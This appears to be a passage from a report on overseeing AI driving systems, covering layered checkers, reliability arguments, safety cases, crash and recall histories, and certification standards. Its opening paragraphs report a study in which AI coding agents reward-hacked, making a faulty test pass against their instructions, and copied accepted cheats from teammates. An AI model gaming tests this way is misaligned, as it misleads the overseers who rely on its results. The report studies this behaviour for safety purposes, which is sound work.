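Agents that can read each other's work can also fail together by copying each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. Agents were instructed not to write code to fit the tests, and to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

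When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work. As a rough illustration, three independent agents that each cheat 7 percent of the time would all cheat in about 0.03 percent of cases. If the second and third each cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing the first agent's cheat accepted, all three would cheat in about 6 percent of cases.

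Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, though nearly all of them saw it marked as rejected. Vaid suggests that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission, that they learn from the record a method that passes the test, or both.

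These percentages don't transfer to driving. All of the tasks were programming problems, and most of the experiments used copies of a single model. They also measured copying, not whether two models would independently miss the same truck. A rule-based checker doesn't read a record of other components' decisions, and an overseer that receives only a scene and a proposed path has nothing to copy. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

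Language-model overseers in a car could still copy each other's mistakes if they read each other's verdicts or share a memory of past manoeuvres. Suppose the checker once accepted a pass into the oncoming lane because it looked only 1.5 seconds ahead. If the recovery model can look up manoeuvres that the checker has accepted, it may pick that one again, and the second acceptance is no evidence that the first was right. Designers can reduce the risk of copying by collecting each overseer's verdict before it sees the others', but this does not remove mistakes the models share from training.

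### A simple channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two small probabilities, that one system fails and that the other contains a design fault, without assuming that the systems fail independently. Their work began with Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems for shutting down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults.

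They call such a channel "possibly perfect". Perfect here means that its design will never cause a critical failure, however long it operates. Assessors can't be certain of that, but they can state a probability that it is false. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The pair fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. The simple channel can fail only if it is imperfect. Assume the worst, which is that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does.
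3. Imperfection is a property of the design and not of the demand. Learning that the complex channel has failed on this demand, perhaps because the demand was hard, doesn't change the probability that the simple channel contains a fault.

The probability that the pair fails is therefore at most the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, multiplied by the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. Hard demands no longer invalidate the multiplication, because only the first probability depends on which demands occur.

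In the truck example, suppose the driving network fails to respond to one stopped vehicle in 1,000, and assessors see a 1 percent chance that the braking checker has any dangerous fault. The product is one in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby use the same two values in their own example and then add a term C for causes that could defeat both channels, such as a shared sensor or a mistaken requirement:

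C + (1 − C) × 0.001 × 0.01

They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, so the total is about 2 in 100,000. If better engineering brought each of the other two numbers down to one in 10,000, their product would fall a thousandfold, but the total would only halve, because it can't fall below the one in 100,000 from common causes.

The method works badly for a second neural network. A network that fails once in 1,000 tests is known to be imperfect, so its probability of imperfection is 1, and the bound for the pair is just the first network's failure rate. Engineers would have to return to the formula that includes r. At r = 0.1, two networks that each fail once in 1,000 demands fail together about once in 10,000, which is five times the total for the possibly perfect checker, before any allowance for common causes. Littlewood and Rushby say that a simple channel also loses its claim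 to perfection if the final testing or verification reveals a fault, and that engineers must then replace the whole channel.

Engineers can at least make a believable claim of this kind about a rule-based checker, because it may be small enough for them to prove its code against a formal specification. But a reactor's protection system reads quantities such as temperature and pressure, while a car's checker has to find obstacles in a messy scene. The proof for Bansal and colleagues' lidar detector covers only obstacles that are tall enough and return a usable signal. Some surfaces absorb the beam, so the detector would certainly be imperfect if perfection meant never missing an obstacle. The claim is plausible only under the proof's conditions, and demands outside those conditions need a separate estimate. If 1 percent of demands fall outside them and the network fails on 1 percent of those,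 the car is unprotected in one demand in 10,000, which is ten times the bound for demands that meet them.

An assessor's beliefs about the two channels can also depend on each other. If the complex channel fails in testing, assessors may wonder whether its developers misread the requirements, and that should lower their confidence in the simple channel too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) treat this dependence as a problem the original argument leaves unsolved. One conservative remedy is to multiply the two claimed bounds and add the doubts about them. An assessor who is 95 percent sure that the complex channel fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90 percent sure that the simple one has less than a one in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, can be 85 percent sure that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands.

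None of this limits false interventions. A checker that brakes constantly could be perfect in the sense used so far, so Littlewood and Rushby require a separate claim about false alarms.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows that the checker meets its specification if certain assumptions hold. For Synergistic Simplex, Bansal and colleagues assume working sensors and leave sensor failures to other methods. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but the proof no longer applies if mud covers the lidar. The driving network may use the same lidar, in which case the mud disables both the network and the checker.

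Littlewood and Rushby mention an accident of this type, involving an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008. It happened because of a poor algorithm for removing spikes from readings of the wing's angle to the airflow. Unlike the flight controls, this software had no diverse backup. Sensor processing can therefore be a single point of failure even when the rest of the system has several channels.

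The specification can also be wrong, and proving that a system meets it will not reveal the error. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the healthier one was supposed to be in charge, but the one selected had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate monitor measured the fuel level independently, but the warning computer was designed to ignore it unless both pump computers had failed.

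The monitor had its own data, and the fault lay in the rule for when to use its output. Littlewood and Rushby suppose that the rule was meant to prevent false alarms, since a working pump computer could determine fuel levels more accurately than the monitor. The investigators recommended that the monitor always be able to trigger a low-fuel warning.

Littlewood and Rushby conclude that checking a component against its own detailed requirements achieves little, because critical software usually meets them and the mistakes are often in the requirements themselves. They propose that the monitor check properties taken from the safety goals of the whole aircraft, such as how much fuel each tank may safely hold. For a car, an equivalent would be a rule such as "the car can always stop before the nearest obstacle". A rule such as "the path crosses no detected object" is easier to prove, but a car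 can satisfy it and still hit a truck it hasn't detected.

Engineers account for all of this through C. If assessors believe that a wrong assumption could defeat both channels on one demand in 10,000, no proof about the checker's code can bring the car's estimated probability of failure below that figure. Lowering it requires work on the assumption itself.

### The case for a single network

A defender of single-network designs could also cite much of this evidence. The A340's monitor and pumps worked, and the failure arose in the connections between the parts. A car with a driver, a checker, a fallback controller and an arbiter has six pairs of components that could interact incorrectly, while a single network has none. Knight and Leveson observe that many faults in large modular systems occur where components connect, and that redundancy can make a system less reliable by adding parts that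 can break.

A single network also has the advantage of joint training. Engineers who build perception separately may train it to find as many objects as possible, even though missing a truck in the lane is far more dangerous than missing a parked car two streets away. Training the whole network on driving quality focuses it on reducing the errors that most affect driving. The network can also balance braking and swerving in one calculation, while two overseers might issue commands that together require more grip than the tyres have.

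A single network is also more direct to test, because the network that drives the test miles is the whole system and its record already includes every interaction. Simulator results lend some support to the case for a single network. The driving network TFv6 did slightly worse on familiar routes with a rule-based guard than without one. In the red-light test, TFv6 alone had fewer collisions than an older network with an overseer. Money for an overseer might sometimes be better spent on improving the driving network.

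Kim and colleagues describe a related view that safety belongs inside the model. Its supporters would train the model on safety from the start, or adjust it afterwards with human feedback or written principles, so that it seldom proposes anything dangerous. But if the model still produces a wrong output, nothing stops that output from reaching the motors.

Joint training can be used in a layered system, as the end-to-end networks in *AutoAgent0* show, but it makes it harder to keep the layers independent. Kim and colleagues want the driver to learn which proposals the checker rejects, but they also want the two to share no parameters or training objectives. A driver trained to satisfy a checker might learn to drive safely, or it might learn which unsafe proposals the checker accepts.

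A company can drive a layered car for 275 million miles too, so direct testing doesn't favor the single network either. But test miles are almost the only evidence available for the single network. Methods for proving properties of neural networks exist, but Bansal and colleagues note that they don't scale to the large networks in current driving systems. The objection about interfaces is the strongest of the four. It is a good reason to keep the checker and the arbiter small, with few connections, and a strong argument against designs in which many learned agents negotiate.

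The single network has the simpler structure, but the layered system is easier to verify for the hazards its checker covers, such as hitting a stationary obstacle. For everything else, such as choosing the right lane or reading a police officer's gestures, the layered car depends on its driving network just as the single-network car does, and needs as many test miles to verify.

### What an argument for a language-based driver must contain

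Engineers bring these kinds of evidence together in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They break the main claim into smaller ones until evidence, such as a test result or a proof, directly supports each one. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents part of a safety case for SimLingo, the network that drives with a vision-language model and can take instructions in words.

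The case's top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use when it drives in the CARLA simulator with a camera as its sensor, among other vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. Changing any of these conditions, for instance by moving to a real street, would require a new argument.

Under the top claim, SimLingo must do five things: process the camera images properly, reach its destination, comment on the driving scene, align its language with its actions, and reject dangerous instructions. The researchers then listed nine situations, including crossing an intersection, overtaking and reversing, and asked what would happen in each if one of these functions failed. They rated each resulting hazard by severity, likelihood and controllability, and wrote a safety goal for each of the highest-priority hazards.

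Instructions create a hazard that ordinary driving networks don't have. A passenger may tell the car to reverse when a pedestrian is behind it, or to speed up as a light turns yellow. The same words can be harmless a minute later, so a list of forbidden phrases isn't enough. The safety case has to show that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions in each situation and accepts safe ones, since a car that refused every instruction would never reach its destination. Standard hazard analysis covers only what can go wrong, so the researchers added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car obeys a reasonable request.

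The result is a partial argument that shows which claims need support, and some of them look hard to support at present. For example, the first function requires SimLingo to process camera images properly, so a complete case would have to address SimLingo's poor results with pedestrians in the Fail2Drive tests. The researchers plan to add claims about ambiguous or malicious instructions, conflicting perceptions and uncertainty.

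The draft also relies on SimLingo to reject dangerous instructions, so the same network screens an instruction and carries it out. A separate checker with a rear sensor could block any reversing path that leads into a pedestrian, whether the path came from a passenger's words, a misread image or a software fault. The claim about collisions would then no longer depend on how well the model understands language. However, a checker that tests only for collisions would still let the car turn the wrong way into a clear one-way street, so the safety case would need evidence that the language model rejects that instruction.

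## What do driverless-car companies use, and how has it failed?

Driverless cars carry passengers every day, so companies have already had to choose between a single network and a layered system. In 2026, Waymo and General Motors (GM) published accounts of how they combine large networks with separate checks. Waymo describes a check it already uses on the road, while GM describes a design without naming any vehicle that runs it.

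### Waymo's validation layer

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), developers in the industry's early days built a separate module for each job, such as detecting pedestrians or telling when a light turns green. Waymo considers this approach unmaintainable at scale and now prefers fewer, larger models. It does not use a network that turns pixels directly into steering commands, because engineers can't easily work out how such a network reaches a decision.

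Waymo has added what it calls an "independent onboard validation layer", which checks every trajectory the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo's design therefore includes a checker and isn't monolithic.

How much the layer protects the car depends on how "independent" it is of the driving network. Waymo's description doesn't specify whether the layer detects objects itself or misses the same objects the network misses. It also doesn't specify what the car does after the layer rejects a path, or how often the layer rejects a safe one.

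The layer is partly a learned system too. Waymo calls it AI-based and mentions reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Such methods may help with traffic laws that are hard to write as formulas. But Waymo could hardly argue that a trained model is "possibly perfect" in Littlewood and Rushby's sense. If separate code enforces the physical limits, Waymo could try to make that argument for that code.

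A second overseer, the Waymo Critic, reviews driving in simulation and on the road. It searches the millions of miles the fleet drives each week for undesirable behaviour, from broken traffic laws to uncomfortable braking. Waymo presents it as a source of feedback for engineers, so its findings improve later versions of the software rather than the path a car is about to take. It also grades how smoothly the car progresses, so it could find unnecessary stops, which crash counts leave out.

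Waymo also says that vision-language models improve reasoning about scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision. Less than three months later, the company recalled its cars because of how they respond to officers directing traffic.

### GM's guardrails

Agarwal (2026), in *Compound AI*, sets out GM's approach. Agarwal, who directs the company's onboard autonomy work, thinks that adding guardrails to an end-to-end network makes it safer but leaves it hard to inspect and to validate. GM's design therefore also makes the network produce results that an engineer can read:

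1. Encoders combine the sensor data into one shared internal representation.
2. Decoders turn that representation into a map and a list of tracked objects.
3. A trajectory generator uses both the internal representation and the decoded results to produce a path.
4. Guardrails test the path against physical limits, the drivable space and safety margins.

The readable list makes it easier to find out why the car did something, but it doesn't give the guardrails independent evidence. Agarwal writes that the guardrails can use the decoders' output, which comes from the same encoders as the path, and mentions no other source. If the encoders miss the stopped truck, the generator may plan a path into it and the guardrails may approve that path.

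Agarwal suggests training the driver with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions, both based on the decoded objects. This training wouldn't penalise the driver for hitting anything the decoders regularly miss, and guardrails that rely on the same decoded objects wouldn't correct the mistake.

GM plans to derive a range of products from this design, from basic driver assistance to driverless personal cars. Agarwal reports no collision rates or tests, so the article is evidence of what GM intends to build, but not of how well the guardrails work.

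### What Waymo's crash record measures

Waymo has the larger public record. Its analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The company found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. It puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95 percent, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

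Waymo has driven far enough for its injury result to be taken seriously. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing even a 20 percent reduction in injuries takes about 161 million miles. Waymo made the comparison with human drivers itself, and the main uncertainty is whether those drivers faced the same roads and conditions.

None of this measures the effect of the validation layer, because the analysis compares human drivers with a whole service, including lidar, detailed maps, remote staff and a choice of where to operate. If human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over the same miles and Waymo's cars had 18, the layer could have prevented 42 of the 60 crashes that the driving network would have had alone. But the network alone could also have had 17 crashes, with the layer causing one more through a needless stop, and the published total would be the same.

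Comparing crash rates before and after Waymo added the layer wouldn't show whether it prevents crashes either, because the driving network and the service area also changed. A better test would replay each rejected path in simulation and count how many would have ended in a crash. Waymo already has a closed-loop simulator in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car, so it could run this test and publish how many rejections didn't prevent a crash.

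Crash counts also miss dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. If a car enters a closed lane and passes the workers without hitting anyone, those miles still count as safe.

### Uber: a detected hazard and a delayed response

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software killed a 49-year-old pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing the road outside a crosswalk, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with an operator at the wheel.

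The software detected her but, according to KQED's account of the board's early findings, classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and predicted different movement for each. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that each new classification made the software treat her as a new object and discard her earlier movements. It therefore couldn't calculate that she was walking into the car's path, and the car didn't slow down.

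Bansal and colleagues' lidar checker would avoid this particular error, although its guarantee doesn't extend to a pedestrian crossing the road.

Uber's software calculated 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed emergency braking, but the car didn't brake. A function named "action suppression" held the braking back. According to IEEE Spectrum, Uber's engineers had added it to avoid unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

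Full braking at that point might not have prevented the collision, but it would have reduced the impact speed. At 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, 1.3 seconds of braking would have cut the car's speed by about 33 km/h. Even moderate braking at 4 m/s² would have cut it by about 19 km/h. A filter could have allowed moderate braking while the software confirmed the hazard.

Two overseers might have made up for the software's failure, but neither did. The first was the operator, whom Uber's design relied on for emergency braking. KQED reports that the operator intervened less than a second before the crash and began braking only after impact.

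The second was Volvo's factory-installed forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. According to the board's *Vehicle Automation Report*, neither was active. IEEE Spectrum attributes this to possible interference between Volvo's radars and Uber's sensors. Interference is a real engineering problem because sensors that disturb each other can't serve as independent evidence, but switching one off without a substitute also removes the check. In draft testimony to the Senate, NTSB (2019) concluded that Uber had removed "a layer of safety redundancy" because it hadn't replaced the full capabilities of Volvo's systems.

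That conclusion concerns the risk Uber took and doesn't establish that Volvo's automatic braking would have saved the pedestrian. Still, this crash comes closer than the others to a direct test of oversight, because the car had a separate overseer that Uber had turned off.

### Cruise: a response that made the crash worse

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her. The robotaxi stopped, then began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath and dragged her 20 feet, as Fortune (2024) reports. She survived with severe injuries.

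The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the causes. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors from its review:

- The software didn't keep track of where the woman was. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs, but it neither classified nor tracked her.
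- It misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and so treated the crash as a side impact.
- It was wrong about the car's own position. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, but the software didn't recognise this and moved forward to reach the kerb.

Pulling over is normally a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition. Here the car had already stopped, and it caused further injury when it tried to find a better place. The first stop shows that the software had detected the collision, but its estimate of the result was wrong, and it chose its next manoeuvre as if that estimate were reliable.

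A collision checker like the one in *AutoAgent0* would probably have approved the manoeuvre. It moves the car's outline along the proposed path and checks for objects in the way. A person under the car is already inside the outline, where a roof lidar can't detect her. Protecting her would have required a different sort of rule, such as one that keeps a car that may have hit a person from moving until somebody confirms that the space beneath it is clear.

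Such a rule needs only weak evidence, since an impact sensor can register a collision without identifying what the car hit. It would leave some cars stopped in traffic after harmless bumps, but that seems acceptable because crashes are rare compared with ordinary braking.

Cruise and GM commissioned this evidence. Cruise hired Exponent for the technical analysis and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that both companies were the law firm's clients and that its report includes almost nothing about their dealings with each other. Their role as clients gives less reason to doubt the technical errors reported, which reflect badly on Cruise, than the account of who knew what afterwards. Fortune reports that in early communications with some regulators, Cruise mentioned only that the car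 had stopped after hitting the woman. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, in part because the company had failed to disclose that the car then dragged her.

### Waymo: cars in closed lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction began months before California acted. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA in July, describes six events in Phoenix in April, five of them on one day. The cars didn't recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned work zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered an active construction area.

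Waymo gives two causes for the May events, and they are different kinds of failure. The software didn't recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, it may have detected the zone and entered it anyway. Waymo doesn't specify in the report which cause applied to each of the seven cars.

The clustering of these failures matters as much as their causes. Seven cars with the same software can all mistake the same row of cones for an open road, which seven human drivers would rarely do. A fleet is therefore exposed to common-cause failure even if every car has several overseers. The company could reduce the damage by remotely closing a stretch of freeway to the whole fleet as soon as one car enters a work zone there by mistake.

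Waymo stopped or limited freeway driving after each cluster and then changed the software. The new version improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. All 3,871 affected cars had the update by 29 June.

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after the June update. Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. Without the number of freeway miles driven in each period, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the update made such entries rarer.

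On 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break. In a traffic break, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, police cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that a crew can clear the road ahead. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. It avoided hitting the patrol cars, so it had presumably detected them as vehicles. But it seems to have missed what their movements meant, which no formula for safe distances covers.

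California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". A spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the incidents in May. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway service elsewhere too. It had offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). City rides continued, and Potter reports that Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

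On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final remedy for it by the end of the month. The interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, which narrows the operational design domain but doesn't repair the software. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

These incidents happened after Waymo published its description of the validation layer. If the layer checked every path, as Waymo describes, it passed the paths that led into the closed lanes. The physical part of the check would pass a path into an empty lane, because the car would hit nothing and break no physical limit. To reject the path, the layer would have to detect the closure, perhaps from the same cones and signs that the driving software had missed or given too little weight. Waymo hasn't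 attributed the incidents to either the driving software or the validation layer.

### Stopping correctly and then moving too soon

Waymo's other November recall followed a collision and concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

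An earlier recall involved school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says some cars stopped or began to stop for a bus with flashing red lights, as the law requires, but drove on before the lights stopped flashing or the stop arm folded in. Waymo updated the cars. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 of them to find out whether the update had failed, because most of the violations came after it, according to Claims Journal.

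In the school-bus cases, as in Cruise's crash, the software responded to the hazard but ended its response too early. Safety depends as much on when a stop ends as on what triggers it, though designers tend to focus on the trigger. A latched Simplex design sets a separate condition for ending the stop. For a school bus, the condition would be that the lights are off and the arm is in. For an officer, it would be a new signal to go, and losing sight of the officer wouldn't count.

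Latching can hold up the drivers behind. If the officer leaves without signalling, or the bus breaks down with its lights on, a latched car waits until somebody releases it.

Floods have exposed the opposite weakness, which is responding too little. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded stretch on a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as a car detecting a flooded lane and possibly slowing down without stopping. Better detection would not have fixed this, because the fault was in the rule for how the car responds once it detects a flood.

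### What remote staff can and can't correct

As part of the July recall, Waymo also allowed more remote assistance for cars that have entered a freeway construction zone. This helps after the mistake, when a person can guide a slow or stationary car out. It offers less protection at the entrance, because nothing prompts a car to request help if it hasn't recognised the closure.

Remote staff can also be too slow to help, even when the car is moving slowly. The Cruise robotaxi dragged the woman at 7.7 mph, a speed at which a car covers 20 feet in less than two seconds. A remote worker could hardly have understood the scene and stopped the car in that time. If the car had needed a worker's permission before it moved, the worker could have looked at the left-hand camera first.

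Requiring permission makes the number of staff a safety matter. Waymo had about 70 people on duty in February 2026, each covering about 43 cars. With the present fleet of 4,488, the same number of people would each cover about 64.

Those ratios are adequate while requests arrive one at a time. But requests can cluster, because cars in the same city meet the same conditions. Hogan notes that officers direct traffic by hand during power cuts and large events, which is also when many cars could need help at once. If 600 cars send a request together and each takes a person 30 seconds, the 70 staff need nine rounds, or four and a half minutes, to answer them all. The last cars wait that whole time, most of them stopped in traffic that is already disrupted.

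Letting the cars proceed when nobody answers would clear the queue, but it would remove the human check when conditions are most unusual. The company could instead hire enough staff for peak demand, improve the onboard software's rules for when a car may proceed so that fewer cars need human approval, or withdraw cars from an area before the queue forms. An orderly withdrawal requires that enough cars can reach a safe parking place without help.

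## What stands in the way of certifying and fitting such oversight?

Waymo and GM could choose how to check their own driving networks. Where a vehicle needs approval before sale, a company also has to convince an independent assessor who will examine only part of the system. Four industry standards describe the evidence the assessor can expect.

### What the four standards require

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor, a crashed computer or a programming error. Engineers have to work out what happens if the overseer misses a hazard, brakes for no reason or responds late, and then build in ways to prevent, detect or withstand the faults that could cause these failures.

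ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when everything works as designed. For example, the lidar checker of Bansal and colleagues can miss a surface that absorbs its beams, even though no part is broken. Engineers have to search for such conditions, then improve the design or keep the car away from them, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Needless braking also counts as a hazard.

In European law, the European Commission also separates "functional safety", which concerns malfunctions, from "operational safety", which concerns problems such as missed detections and fog. It requires assessors to be competent in the standards for both.

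ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary specification from December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. For a learned overseer, engineers would have to state how often it may miss a hazard, show that its data represent the roads where the car will drive, and keep checking its performance in use. A carmaker that rents a general-purpose vision-language model usually can't inspect the training data, which makes it hard to show that the data represent those roads.

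UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for the whole vehicle. It sets no pass mark for driving, but the manufacturer must have its argument and evidence independently assessed. If the manufacturer claims that a checker prevents collisions with stopped vehicles, it needs evidence about the sensor, the checker, the arbiter and the brakes. It also needs measurements from the road that would show if the claim were false.

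### Dividing a requirement between two components

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements by *automotive safety integrity level*, from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the harm (1 to 3), how often the situation arises (1 to 4) and how hard it is for people to avoid the harm (1 to 3). The standard uses a table to set the level, but adding the ratings gives the same result: a total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management (QM).

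Suppose the car fails to brake for the stopped truck. The crash could kill someone (3), cars meet traffic ahead on almost every trip (4), and nobody on board can brake (3). The total is 10, so the braking requirement is level D. If a driver could usually brake in time, the last rating would be 2 and the requirement would be level C.

Engineers have no accepted way to develop a large driving network to level D. The standard lets them divide the requirement instead, provided that two sufficiently independent components can each meet it alone:

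| First component | Second component | Possible use for the truck example |
|---|---|---|
| D | QM | A braking checker at D and the driving network at QM |
| C | A | A lidar checker at C and a simpler radar brake at A |
| B | B | A lidar checker and a radar checker, both at B |

The D and QM split suits the doer/checker design, but it applies only to hazards that the checker covers. If the checker does not check for red lights, the requirement to stop at them stays with the network at its full integrity level. ISO 21448 also still applies to the network.

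To show independence, engineers look for causes that could disable both components and for faults that could spread from one to the other. Two copies of the same program don't count as independent. If the network and the checker have separate computers but share a battery, a power failure stops both, so the power supply must meet level D or have a separate backup. The network, a QM component, could also disable the level D checker if it can flood the checker's data link with messages. The arbiter needs level D as well, because the checker's veto passes through it.

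Dividing the requirement doesn't relax the target for random hardware failures. At level D, such failures should violate the safety goal less than once in 100 million hours. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, drives about 11 million hours a year, so it should have fewer than one such violation every nine years. The target doesn't cover programming mistakes or the network's failure to recognise a truck.

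### Why a level D label proves little

A level applies to a requirement and sets how rigorously engineers should work to meet it. A component doesn't achieve a level just because it has the most important job. In the four-agent framework described earlier, Azarafza and colleagues assigned level D to their Safety agent as a design assumption, based on a language model's recommendations and human review.

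A threshold error in that agent illustrates the work still to be done. When an obstacle is closer than the emergency braking distance, the agent raises its collision risk to at least 0.9, but it selects a safe stop only when the risk is *above* 0.9. If nothing else raises the risk, it is exactly 0.9 and this rule doesn't stop the car, although other rules still might. For level D software, ISO 26262 highly recommends testing values at and around each threshold, which should catch an error like this.

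A language model that judges scenes as the car drives would be much harder to develop to level D than that agent, which follows fixed rules while driving. Engineers would need a specification precise enough to determine whether any answer is correct, and evidence that small changes in the image or wording don't reverse the model's answer. It is more realistic to let the model propose manoeuvres at QM, with no level D requirement, while a fixed checker and a timer, both developed to level D, reject bad proposals and late ones.

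### Driving rules in December 2026

The major rules differ in whether they require an overseer, a fallback or a safety case:

| Rules | Status | Separate overseer | Fallback | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Approved in June 2026; the type-approval regulation is not yet in force | Not prescribed | Required | Required |
| European Union | In force | Self-diagnosis required, but not assigned to a separate component | Required | Required in substance, as a documented safety concept |
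| United States (federal) | Performance rules in preparation | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| United Kingdom | Act passed, detailed rules in preparation | Depends on the detailed rules | Depends on the detailed rules | Depends on the detailed rules |
| China | Mandatory standard awaiting approval in June 2026 | Depends on the final text | Expected, following the UN rules | Expected, following the UN rules |

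The UN's vehicle forum approved two regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a model for national standards, which countries that vote for it must consider but may decline to adopt. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of No. 185 on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, it counts as adopted after six months and can enter into force at the end of January 2027.

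GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists what the global regulation requires: a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after sale, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. As Sidley notes, the regulation sets no single performance threshold. This allows many designs but leaves more to each assessor's judgement.

The rules don't appear to exclude a monolithic design, in which a single AI model does all the driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed in October considering whether such systems need their own requirements. It was concerned that the model's decisions are hard to inspect, reproduce and trace after a crash. Britain pointed out that some requirements in No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them.

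Another British paper considered approving a driving system separately from the vehicle. An overseer from an outside supplier might be more independent than one the carmaker built, and separate approval could avoid repeated assessments. But the paper warns that requirements may be hard to split, that companies may withhold information and that legal responsibility may become unclear. For example, a supplier that doesn't know how the carmaker's brakes behave can't prove that its overseer will stop the car.

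The European Commission's rules require a driving system to diagnose its own faults, assess whether it can still drive, and stop if it can't. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² except after a severe failure. Much like a latched Simplex design, it may drive again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. After a crash, it must aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition. This requirement might not have prevented Cruise's robotaxi from pulling over with a pedestrian underneath, because it pulled over to reach that condition.

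Approval authorities simulate a fault in individual units and check how the car responds. These tests won't reveal a blind spot that the network and the checker share, because neither unit has a fault. Scenario tests have to find it instead. Authorities also check whether the car blocks lanes by making too many safety stops, so an overseer that prevents every collision but constantly stops the car could fail. The car must record each emergency manoeuvre and safety stop with its software version, which helps investigators count interventions. However, a rejected path that leads to neither may go unrecorded.

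The European scheme has limited each type of driverless vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. In March 2026 the European Commission lifted that limit, but only for automated valet parking at speeds up to 30 km/h.

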